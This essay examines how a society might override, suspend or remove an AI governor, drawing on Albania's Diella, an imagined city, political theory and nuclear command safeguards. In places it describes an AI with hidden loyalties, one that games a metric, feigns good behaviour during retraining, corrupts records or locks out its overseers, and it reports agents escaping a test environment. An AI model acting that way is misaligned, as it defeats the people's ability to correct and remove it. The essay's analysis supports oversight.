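# How a society can override or remove an AI that governs it

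## What an AI governor is, and what it means to remove one

An AI governor is an artificial intelligence system that exercises public power over people. It might allocate public money, run services, direct police or armed forces, or decide cases such as benefit claims. The term depends on a system's power rather than its title, so it covers software that sets the amount of a fine, even if officials call it a tool, but not an avatar that has a seat in cabinet and no decisions to make. Removing an AI governor means ending both its authority and its practical ability to exercise that authority, either of which can continue without the other.

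AI systems in government differ in how much a human does between the software's output and its effect on people. Some only advise. In March 2023, Romania's government introduced Ion, an "AI councilor" meant to analyse and summarise what citizens wanted. *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril's survey for the research group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the prime minister's live conversation with Ion turned out to be staged and that Ion's website stopped responding in early 2025. Brazil's Alice, which flags suspicious tenders, is more useful. The federal comptroller offers it to states and municipalities, and *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a paper on corruption among AI agents in government roles, cites it alongside the Albanian system described below.

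At the next level up, the software prepares a decision and an official signs it. The official legally makes the decision, but how much control they have in practice depends on whether they have the time and information to refuse.

At the far end, the decision takes effect without a person having to act on it. From 2016, under Australia's Robodebt scheme, government computers compared tax and welfare records, calculated supposed overpayments and sent out debt notices, mostly without any official checking the sum. Nobody would call this crude arithmetic AI today, but the software had authority over the people who got the notices.

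### Diella, the minister without a ministry

The best-known system claimed to be an AI governor is Albania's Diella. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the government's digital infrastructure, launched it in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the world's first AI minister, responsible for public procurement, and promised "100% incorruptible" tenders.

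The appointment gave Diella no legal status. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the decree in which President Bajram Begaj approved the new cabinet does not list Diella. Article 2 of the decree instead makes Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Under Article 100 of the constitution, every member of the Council of Ministers must be a natural person. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he did not call the role a ministerial post, Courthouse News reported. A few days later, Rama played parliament a video in which the avatar called itself "constitutional", and the opposition walked out.

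Diella has not decided much in practice either. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot". Ten months later, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that Rama said Diella would eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate bids, but that the government had not yet explained how. Neither account names a tender that Diella has decided.

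The government now aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, announced this aim in September 2026 at the signing of a six-month support agreement with UNOPS, the United Nations' project and procurement office.

It is less clear how much the AI will decide. In Paris on 10 November, Rama set the goal of running procurement entirely with artificial intelligence, according to 24 ore's *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi*. A week later in Albania, he presented a new model of centralised purchasing in which technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions. 24 ore's *Më pak burokraci* reported that Diella introduced the reform in a video message. A second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", is to join Diella,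 according to Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

Rama's speech, which the government published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, is the most specific account so far. Diella is to oversee the drafting of technical specifications, calculation of price ceilings, and examination and scoring of bids. It would also fill a virtual file on each business from more than 40 public registers. When Rama spoke, work on building the system was about to start. If a human official signs every award, this arrangement would still fall in the middle of the scale. But a specification that only one bidder can meet decides a tender before anyone scores a bid, so an AI with decisive influence over the specifications could govern procurement even while people sign every award.

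Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews, which cites an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. The agency's director, its deputy director and two owners of technology companies face charges, though nobody had been indicted as of August 2026. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The contract for Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. The case was still open on Diella's first anniversary, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The people with the easiest access to a future procurement AI therefore work for an agency whose leaders are accused of rigging procurement, although none of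 this shows that anyone has tampered with Diella.

### A city to think with

Diella has too little power to show what taking power away from an AI would involve, so an imaginary city is a better example. The city has half a million people, and its council has given three jobs to one AI system. The AI moves money between departments, within a yearly total that the council approves by vote. It runs the water supply, setting pumps and valves and dosing chlorine. It also answers emergency calls and sends out ambulances, fire engines and police cars. To do these jobs, it has payment authority at the city's bank, the passwords to the pump controllers, and a data link to a screen in every emergency vehicle. The city still employs some of the staff who used to do this work.

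The smallest power people can hold over such a system is the override, a human decision that replaces one of the AI's. For example, the AI sends the nearest ambulance to a fall in a care home, and a supervisor who has just heard that someone else is having a heart attack redirects it. The AI then makes the next decision as before. Even an override requires that people feel entitled to contradict the AI. A critic in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* worried that people would not feel entitled to contradict Diella, the minister, and described the idea behind it as "the machine is perfect, and we cannot go against its decisions anyway".

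A veto blocks an action before it takes effect. Suppose the AI proposes to move two million from road repairs to policing, and the council's finance committee has 48 hours to refuse the transfer before it happens. The committee can refuse without offering a better plan, and the money then stays in road repairs.

Engineers and lawyers distinguish two arrangements for human control. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If that person is asleep or overwhelmed, a system of the first kind does nothing, while one of the second kind keeps acting. Which arrangement a city can use depends mostly on how long a decision can wait. The city can keep a person in the loop for large transfers of money. It can hardly do so for chlorine dosing, which needs adjusting around the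 clock, and in emergency dispatch, waiting for approval may lead to more deaths than the occasional bad decision would. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) describes a similar range, from tools that only propose an action to systems that run continuously, subject only to a human override. He finds the problem of stopping hardest with the most autonomous systems, which a human oversees only occasionally, if at all.

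Suspension is a temporary halt to the AI's authority or operation, pending review. It can be partial. For example, the council might leave the AI in charge of dispatch but take it off the water supply for three days while engineers test the pumps and the old operators run them by hand. Suspension is already familiar for human office-holders. Albania's special anti-corruption court suspended Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister in the same cabinet that Diella supposedly joined, and the Constitutional Court left the measure in force, according to Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026). A suspended minister loses her power almost at once because it consists largely of other people acting on her signature, but an AI under the same kind of court order would still have the passwords to the systems it runs.

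Removal therefore takes two acts. The council repeals the ordinance that gave the AI its powers, and staff cancel its bank authority, change the passwords and cut the link to the vehicles. If the council only repeals the ordinance, the AI still controls the money, systems and vehicles. Officials may still have a duty to obey orders issued in the AI's name, whoever is issuing them, if staff cut its access but the ordinance stays in force. Diella, by contrast, appears to have a title without power. As far as the public record shows, Rama could withdraw the title without changing the outcome of any tender.

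Finally, correction changes the system itself. Engineers repair its code, retrain it or rewrite its instructions, and it stays in office or returns to it. This is often the mild option, but a city that makes it easy for engineers to correct a governor also makes it easy for a dishonest engineer to corrupt it, because both take the same access.

### Three failures behind the same symptom

Suppose ambulances start reaching the city's eastern district four minutes later than anywhere else. At least three different things could be wrong.

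The code may be faulty. Perhaps the map still contains a bridge that closed last month, and the AI keeps routing vehicles over it. The delays then occur on routes that use the bridge, and nobody benefits from them. Engineers can reproduce the bad routes by replaying the same calls, and can find them in the system's own records. Dispatchers can override the routes by hand for an afternoon while someone fixes the map. If the fault is more serious, or nobody can find it, the city may have to suspend the dispatch function, but it has no reason to depose the governor.

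Somebody may also have subverted the system, which means that an adversary, outside or inside, has gained control of it or planted hidden behaviour in it. A private ambulance company that sells subscriptions in the east might have bribed a contractor to make the public service slower there. Each dispatch would look defensible on its own, and the bias would be visible only across many of them. The slower service could instead benefit the mayor, if the mayor's opponents live in the east and the AI has a hidden loyalty, which is a concealed disposition to serve one person or group against those it officially serves. Two weeks after Diella's appointment, Kayser-Bril described the same risk in procurement, where someone could alter the code, or poison the data the system learns from, to favour certain bidders "without leaving a trace".

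Having the usual staff correct a subverted AI is a poor remedy, because one of them may have subverted it. The city has to suspend the system, block the access the adversary used, and rebuild it from a copy made before the tampering. Removing the AI is not enough, because the adversary remains and can subvert its successor.

In the remaining case, nobody has tampered with anything, but the AI pursues aims hostile to the people it governs. Suppose its training rewarded a low average response time, and it now pursues that figure even when this harms residents. The east is hard to reach, so withholding vehicles from it improves the average. This may look like success from outside, because the citywide numbers are excellent and service in the east improves while auditors are there. Trying to correct the AI by retraining it is risky, because a capable system has a reason to preserve its aim and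 may behave well during retraining so that it is left in charge. Its records also stop being reliable evidence. Perez distinguishes AI from older machinery on this basis, since a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a capable agent can work against the mechanisms meant to stop it and corrupt the evidence for using them. The remedy is to remove the AI through channels it does not control.

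Telling these apart from outside can be very hard. In July 2026, about seven hundred OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company noticed the break-in and ended it with no idea who was responsible. Perez recounts that four more days passed before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. Hugging Face could stop the attack without a diagnosis, which is a good argument for suspension as the first response in the city too, at least where people can take over the work safely. Suspension makes sense under all three explanations, but the next step depends on the cause. If the city mistakes a map error for hostility, it loses a working dispatch service. Mistaking hostility for a map error is worse, because the city then patches the map and restores the powers of a system that may now know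 what the engineers look for.

### Four questions for any power to stop

Perez argues that the term "kill switch" is misleading because it describes a device, while stopping something is an institutional practice with rules about who does it and when. He asks four questions about this practice: what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. All four are easy to answer for an escalator. There is a red button, anyone may press it, the danger is a person caught in the steps, and recognising that takes no expertise.

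Being technically able to stop an AI does not settle the other questions about removing it. In June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its AI models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The models could be stopped, but the parties still disagreed about whose decision it should have been, what evidence would have justified it, and who had the final say on whether the models were safe.

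In the city, some of the AI's functions are easier to stop than others. Budgeting can pause for a week with some late payments, but pumps may need to be shut down in a set order, and dispatch cannot stop until people are ready to answer the phones. It is also hard to decide who should have the power to stop the AI. The mayor is the obvious choice, but would also be the obvious suspect if the AI turned out to be secretly loyal to someone. Albania's decree has in effect given this power to the prime minister by making him responsible for Diella's functioning.

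Someone has to decide beforehand whether a four-minute delay in one district is enough evidence to act on, and how many weeks it must last. Otherwise people will argue about it during the emergency. Ambulance crews will probably notice the pattern long before any auditor does, but their word may count for little against that of the engineers who built the system. Albania already has a version of this last problem. DW reported that, as of October 2025, the government had published nothing about Diella's training data, its code or the people supervising it, which leaves most of the relevant knowledge inside AKSHI.

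## Why a society needs the power to remove its governor

The best-known arguments for being able to remove a ruler concern kings, legislatures and dictators, and some of their assumptions about rulers are untrue of an AI. Most of the reasoning still applies, and where it doesn't, a society usually needs the power of removal more.

### Locke, Madison and Popper

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people entrust power to a government to protect their lives, liberties and possessions. A government that turns against this purpose forfeits its power, and the people may set up another. Locke makes the people the judges of whether a ruler has broken the trust, because anyone who appoints a deputy must still have the power to discard him. The deputy need not have promised anything or even have a mind, so the argument also applies to an AI that a council puts in charge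 of its water supply.

Locke's examples of forfeiture fit the three failures in the imaginary city fairly well. A ruler who delivers the people to a foreign power resembles a subverted AI. One who abandons his duties, so that nobody carries out the laws, resembles an AI whose code has broken down completely. A legislature that seizes the property it exists to protect resembles an AI with hostile aims. Locke expects people to bear even "great mistakes" without revolt, so he would not depose a governor for an ordinary blunder such as a closed bridge on a map.

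He also argues that the means of escape has to exist beforehand, because telling people that they may replace their government once they are already in chains is "rather mockery than relief". His closing paragraph warns about open-ended grants of power. A society that gives a legislature power forever cannot take it back while that government lasts, unless the rulers forfeit it, whereas a society that sets a time limit gets its power back when the time runs out. This is a good reason for the city to put an expiry date in the ordinance that empowers the AI. The council could then end the AI's rule without proving that anything had gone wrong.

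In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison defended the proposed United States constitution, which he wanted to stop one part of the government from absorbing the others. He argued that government would need no controls if angels governed. Dependence on the people is the main control, in his view, but experience shows that "auxiliary precautions" are also needed. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", meaning that each branch needs the legal means to resist the others and its officials need a personal motive to use them.

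In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political theory should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule, as it had since Plato. Asking who should rule leads to answers like "the wisest", which are little help when the rulers turn out to be less wise than people hoped. He sorted governments into those that the ruled can remove without bloodshed, for example by an election, and those that they can remove only by a successful revolution, which in most cases means not at all. He called the first kind democracy and the second tyranny, and he preferred a bad policy in a democracy to submission to even a wise tyranny. In a 1988 essay for The Economist, *The open society and its enemies revisited*, he made bloodless removal the fundamental problem of political theory.

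Rama's promise of "100% incorruptible" tenders in Albania answers Plato's question of who should rule by offering a better ruler. It leaves open what people can do if that ruler turns out worse than promised.

### Which premises carry over to an AI

Popper's argument rests only on the premise that governments are not always good or wise, and nobody can guarantee that an AI would always be both. He also suspected that rulers have rarely been above average, morally or intellectually. A very capable AI might prove him wrong about intellect, but he said his case did not depend on this opinion. Madison wrote that a government of angels would need no controls, but a council could not safely exempt an AI on that ground, since an AI that behaves like an angel in testing may behave differently in office.

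Madison's remedy applies less well to an AI. If the city uses a second copy of its AI to audit the first, both copies will have the same training and probably the same faults, and neither will have a personal interest in resisting the other. Madison also wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, but whoever chooses the model appoints both the governor and the auditor.

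Locke assumed that people would notice when a ruler turned against them. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government generally rest on a similar unstated assumption, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A legislature can delegate power to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. If the agent understands the legislature far better than the legislature understands the agent, monitoring stops working. Rost is writing about a superintelligence, and a dispatch system is far less capable, but residents of the eastern district would already find it hard to tell a bad map from a bribe. Rost adds a requirement that doesn't apply to institutions staffed by people. The power to shut the governor down must be guaranteed technically as well as by law, and using it must not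 take more ability than the overseers have.

Every human ruler eventually dies, and the succession gives people another chance to end a tyranny. This limit is weaker for an AI, or missing altogether, because an AI need not age and its operators can keep moving it to new hardware. A grant of power "for ever" could therefore be permanent.

The other limit is that human rulers need helpers. Popper observed that even the most powerful tyrant depends on his secret police, his henchmen and his hangmen, and has to make concessions to keep them. This holds, he added, as long as no single man can gather enough physical power to dominate everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a similar point about states. States have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and the paper traces much of the growth of public education and political rights to this need.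 A state that could get its labour, revenue and soldiers from machines would have less reason to respond to its citizens.

People who carry out a ruler's orders can also refuse. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that the missiles on his warning system were a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this as a kind of disobedience, in a system that favoured protocol, and asks whether military AI can leave room for it. Officers still have to drive the police cars that the city's AI sends, and they could refuse to go, but the AI can close a valve or empty an account without anyone's agreement. A formal power of removal therefore has to provide some of the protection that death and disobedience provide against human rulers.

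### Fifty years of government

An invented example shows roughly how much the power to remove an AI governor is worth. Suppose a year of human rule, including its usual mistakes, is worth 1, a year under a sound AI is worth 1.5, and a year under a failed AI is worth −5. The AI has a 2% chance of failing each year, and a failed AI never recovers.

Fifty years of human rule are worth 50. If nobody can remove the AI, the chance that it is still sound in year *t* is 0.98^*t*, so the expected value of that year is

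1.5 × 0.98^*t* − 5 × (1 − 0.98^*t*).

Over fifty years this adds up to about −47.5. The AI's expected total matches or exceeds that of human rule for the first seven years. But it has a 64% chance of failing at some point in the fifty years, and the failure then lasts for the rest of that time.

Now suppose that people can replace the AI after one bad year with another that has the same 2% risk. Each year is worth 0.98 × 1.5 − 0.02 × 5 = 1.37 on average, and fifty years are worth 68.5. Since the replacements are no more reliable than the first AI, the whole gain of 116 comes from ending failures sooner. Little of it depends on finding a good replacement, because the city still gets about 62 if it returns to human rule for good after the first failure.

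The totals change with the failure rate as follows, with human rule always at 50.

| Chance of failure each year | AI that nobody can remove | AI replaced after one bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| 0.5% | 36.8 | 73.4 |
| 1% | 4.2 | 71.8 |
| 2% | −47.5 | 68.5 |
| 5% | −136.0 | 58.8 |
| 10% | −191.8 | 42.5 |

A replaceable AI beats human rule as long as its chance of failure is below about 7.7% a year. Above that, the city should not appoint an AI, even if removal works perfectly. An AI that nobody can remove beats human rule only if its chance of failure is below about 0.32% a year, or one failure in 315 years. Showing that a system is this reliable with 95% confidence would take more than 900 years of operation without a failure, or more than 90 years in each of ten cities running it independently.

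Removal may not always work. Suppose that people try to remove a failed AI at the end of each bad year and succeed half the time. If they can try again the next year, the total is still 62.5, and each attempt needs only a 23% chance of success for the AI to beat human rule. But suppose the first attempt is also the last, because the AI then changes the passwords. A 50% chance of success now gives a total of 1.6, and removal has to work about 88% of the time for the AI to beat human rule. A city should therefore care at least as much about being able to try again as about the odds of any single attempt.

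In the same model, if nobody could remove a failed ruler but it had a one in twenty chance each year of dying and being replaced by a sound successor, the total would be about 5.5 instead of −47.5.

### Objections to the power

If a good AI, more competent than any human government, could never fail, it would do better without people interfering, and the power to remove it would have no benefit. But with a 2% risk of failure, keeping that power is worth a considerable loss in the AI's value to the city. Oversight could reduce the value of a sound AI from 1.5 a year to about 1.12 before human rule became the better choice. The power of removal also interferes less than a veto does. The city has to pay for spare staff and drills, but the AI can still send ambulances without waiting for approval.

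Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, rejects the objection for a different reason. He uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which people are unfree if someone can interfere with their choices at will, even if that power is never used. A benevolent AI would therefore dominate people, as a kind owner dominates a pet, unless they could contest its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. So Sparrow would want controls even on Madison's angels. His argument may not persuade someone who cares only about how well people are governed, and for that reader the case has to rest on the fifty-year totals. In his 1988 essay, Popper gives a reason somewhere between these two, which is that even a benevolent dictator robs everyone else of their responsibility.

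Sparrow's argument is also a reason not to rely on a formal power that people couldn't use in practice. He doubts that people could limit a superintelligence at all, and concludes that they have strong reason to halt research that might produce one.

The power to remove an AI governor can itself be misused or undermined. A blackmailer could threaten to switch off emergency dispatch without needing to corrupt it, a faction could use the power to install its own governor, and the AI may have an incentive to weaken that power. Madison had a similar worry about giving the executive an absolute veto over the legislature. He wrote that the executive might not use the veto firmly enough in ordinary times, and that in extraordinary times it "might be perfidiously abused". He suggested linking the executive to one branch of the legislature, so that its defence would not rest on the veto alone.

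This objection is serious. Suppose, in the example, that whoever captures the power to remove the AI can install a governor worth −5 a year that nobody can remove. Even if removal works perfectly until then, the AI is a worse choice than human rule once the risk of capture exceeds about one in 400 a year. Keeping the risk that low is hard, and a city that cannot do so has a reason not to appoint an AI. It has much less reason to appoint one and give up the power to remove it, because that power is still worth having until the risk of capture reaches 2% a year, the same as the risk of failure it protects against.

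People may also misuse the power to remove their governor. Locke's critics said that the people are ignorant and always discontented, so no government would last if they could replace it whenever they took offence. He replied that people are slow to give up even faulty arrangements, and that they act only when "a long train of abuses" shows them what a ruler intends. He pointed out that England's revolutions had always brought the country back to king, lords and commons. His reply is weaker for an AI than it was for kings. People hesitate to rebel partly because rebellion is dangerous, and a lawful procedure takes away most of that danger, so a council might remove an AI after one bad week.

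Popper claimed only that dismissal by majority vote is the best procedure so far invented, not that majorities are usually right. The city can survive some needless removals. Suppose that each one leads to one chaotic year, worth −2. The city can make this mistake five times in fifty years and still total about 52, slightly better than under human rule. A sixth mistake takes the total below 50. The city would have to make 35 to do worse than with an AI that nobody can remove.

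Milder remedies should make such mistakes rarer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats resistance to AI rule as a sign that the AI lacks authorisation, that the reasons for its decisions are opaque, or that people cannot contest them. Residents who can have a decision properly reviewed have less reason to demand the removal of the whole system.

Finally, an AI might have interests that count morally. In *A democratic way of controlling artificial general intelligence*, Salmi (2022) imagines AI systems with their own values and goals living as citizens in a democracy. He compares their current status as property with slavery, and asks whether it would be wrong to own them. If an AI had moral status, deleting it might wrong it, but removing it from office is different, since human ministers also have moral status and losing an election does not violate it. In the democracies Salmi uses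 as his model, citizens choose their leaders for limited terms, so an AI citizen would have no claim to permanent office.

Voting rights for AI would be harder to reconcile with the power to remove an AI governor. Salmi recognises that autonomous AI systems could make humans a minority. A governor whose copies could vote might then keep itself in office. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that if AI systems with moral status already outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have more influence, but that this doesn't mean people should want that outcome while they are still deciding whether to create such systems.

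### How much harm the case has to assume

Bales mainly asks whether AI systems that acquired great power would disempower people. He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment: domination, in which AI has illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build good day-to-day lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. None of these follows automatically from AI becoming powerful, because one party can gain the power to do things without taking it from another. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and the patients gain too.

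In Bales's view, AI could cause the most drastic kinds of disempowerment only if it became extraordinarily powerful. The case for expecting them is strongest if AI systems are far more capable than people and have goals so broad that no amount of resources satisfies them. People must also have failed to make those goals compatible with human flourishing. For AI to disempower people by taking control of them, it must also be in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to want their labour or fear their resistance. Force must also serve it better than trade. Bales considers the existing arguments for such claims speculative and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

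This weakens any case for removal that starts from permanent enslavement or the loss of civilisation, but the ordinary case rests on much smaller failures. If a failed AI in the fifty-year example did neither harm nor good, and so was worth 0 a year instead of −5, an AI that nobody can remove would still total only 46.7, less than human rule. A software fault or a bribed contractor can cause a failure of that size without the AI wanting anything. People also hand power to an AI governor voluntarily, so one of the conditions on Bales's list is already met. He finds it "relatively clear" that very capable AI systems in charge of crucial military and economic systems would dominate people in the potential sense, meaning that they could control people illegitimately even if they never did. Sparrow objects to exactly this kind of domination, which a working power of removal is meant to prevent.

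Part of Bales's reassurance also depends on people keeping that power. He argues that an AI that used force would risk retaliation, perhaps including an attempt to shut it down, so it might prefer peaceful trade. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose such leverage without any takeover, as AI gradually replaces them in the economy and the state. Bales mentions this kind of gradual route but sets it aside to concentrate on takeover. The city could start down this route by not replacing its last pump operators when they retire.

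## Keeping the weapons trigger in human hands

A city whose AI runs the water supply can still hire new pump operators after the last ones retire, and learn to run the supply by hand again. It may not get that chance if the council has also given the AI a fleet of armed police drones. To remove the AI, staff have to get into pumping stations and a server room, and the drones can keep them out. Ordinances, court orders and passwords only help people who can safely act on them, so whoever designs a power of removal has to settle who controls the weapons first.

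Force also comes first because nobody can undo a mistaken launch. Removing an AI helps by ending its failures sooner, but a missile strike is over before anyone can remove the AI that launched it. At a 2% risk of failure a year, the replaceable AI in the fifty-year example fails once on average and still gains the city the equivalent of 18.5 years of human rule. If each failure also does irreversible harm that outweighs this gain, as a nuclear war would by far, the city does better without the AI, however quickly it can remove it.

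### Two duties of command

The people who command nuclear weapons must make sure that the weapons never fire without authority and always fire when someone with authority orders it. The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one duty tend to weaken the other. If nobody can find a bomb's unlocking code, nobody can misuse the bomb, but it can't deter an attack either. A bomb that any crew can fire will still work after the capital is destroyed, but one disturbed officer could start a war with it.

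Requiring human consent mainly serves the "never" duty. Suppose an officer has a 1% chance of being willing to fire without authority, and a 5% chance of failing to carry out a genuine order because of injury, panic or conscience. If two officers must act together, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls from 1% to 0.01%, while the chance of a genuine order failing rises from 5% to 9.75%. That is a good trade for almost anyone who fears an accidental war more than a failed retaliation.

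The figures rest on the assumption that the two officers go wrong independently. This is reasonable for madness or bribery, but two officers who read the same forged order or watch the same faulty screen will probably make the same mistake. Two copies of one AI would be even more likely to do so.

The "always" duty is also much weaker for most of a city's uses of force than for a nuclear state, which wants its enemies to be certain of retaliation. A police force does not need to promise anyone an instant shot. If a drone has to wait for an officer's approval, the usual harm is that a suspect gets away. The delay will sometimes lead to a death, but the case for requiring human approval to fire is easier to make at home than in war.

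### From the president's order to the warhead

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president proves his identity with a code from a card that he or an aide carries, and a military command centre then sends a short coded message to the forces. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers compare this message with codes from a safe that neither can open alone. They enter an unlocking code and, at the same moment, turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach. Normally a second crew in another launch centre has to send the same command, and other crews in the squadron can cancel it.

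This two-person rule also applies in peacetime, when nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. But the officers check only whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

Coded locks protect against unauthorized use by people who physically hold a weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were mounted on allied aircraft and missiles. The lock interrupts the circuit that arms the warhead until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts, and engineers placed them so deep inside the warhead that trying to bypass them would probably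 ruin it.

Military services have often resented these locks, because a crew that cannot receive the code cannot fire. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denies this. British missile submarines can still fire without a code from shore. Each carries a handwritten letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if the British state no longer exists. This arrangement favours "always" over "never", but still leaves the last decision to a person.

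A coded lock works because the people who hold the weapon do not hold the code. An AI governor that relayed the codes, or maintained the software that checks them, would in effect hold both the weapon and the code. The city would need to send its approval over a channel the AI does not run, to a lock the AI cannot reprogram.

The Soviet Union went further than Britain. Its leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they gave an order, and in 1985 they put into service a system called Perimeter, which the journalist David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Once the leadership switched it on in a crisis, sensors looked for the flash, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while the system tested its links to the General Staff. The generals kept the decision as long as the links worked. If the sensors detected explosions and the links had failed,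 the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could send up command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet planners had also considered a version with no officers, but the leadership rejected it. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait out an uncertain warning instead of launching at once. This is a serious argument, and it applies to any system that guarantees a response. But the officers in the bunker could not have asked anyone what had happened, and all their information would have come from the same machine that had passed the decision to them. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could not deter anyone who did not know about it.

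### Petrov's five missiles

People who argue for keeping a person in this position usually cite Stanislav Petrov's refusal to believe a missile warning. He was on duty on the night of 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very bad. At about a quarter past midnight, a siren sounded and a screen reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes the system reported four more.

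An American missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would have needed part of that time to decide what to do. Within about five minutes of the first alarm, Petrov reported by telephone that the system had malfunctioned. He was not sure, and later put the odds that he was right at about even. He told the BBC in 2013 that he did not know he was right until 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

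Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellite system. Ground radars also showed nothing, though a real missile would still have been below their horizon. Investigators later concluded that the satellite system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

The case proves that a person can use knowledge that the machine lacks, but not that people usually do. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. Petrov thought his colleagues, who unlike him had purely military training, would have passed the alarm on. It is also unclear how close the world came to war, because Petrov could not launch anything. His superiors and then the political leadership would have had to believe the warning too.

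A programmer could also have written some of Petrov's reasoning into the software, for example by making it treat a warning of fewer than fifty missiles as doubtful. But that rule would have failed in a false alarm at the American air defence command, NORAD, four years earlier. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning computers, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers compared the warning with what the satellites and radars were detecting and established in about six minutes that there was no attack. A second source of information that did not pass through the faulty computer helped them more than anyone's intuition about how wars begin. An AI governor that controls all the screens could take away that second source even if humans still control the trigger.

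### When a person is too slow, or wrong

The case for letting machines fire is strongest in air defence. A missile that skims the sea at 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, may come over a ship's horizon 28 kilometres away, which leaves 40 seconds. An officer who takes ten seconds to check and approve each target can deal with four missiles in that time, and an attacker who knows this will send twenty. Requiring approval from outside the ship makes it even more vulnerable, because the enemy can disarm it by jamming its radio.

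People also make terrible mistakes when they control the weapons themselves. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members told the captain it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigators thought stress had probably led the crew to distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

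The machine's data were better than the crew's reading of them, but that doesn't mean the machine should have made the decision. Aegis could measure height and speed but could not identify the type of aircraft, and under an automatic rule to fire at anything unidentified that came too close, it might have killed the same people. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, had been following the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. A second opinion from him would have helped more than a faster officer or a faster computer.

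The Patriot, an American air defence system, shows what can go wrong with more automation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its software classified targets and recommended engagements, and it could also fire by itself. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no friendly identification signal from it. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the classification and fired. They could not easily check with anyone because their communications equipment had not arrived, and according to the British inquiry, their training had concentrated on recognising threats, with little on false alarms.

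On 2 April another battery saw what looked like a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to readiness, intending only to prepare. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, destroying an American F/A-18 and killing its pilot, Nathan White. The crew had physical control of the trigger but did not know that readying the launchers would fire them.

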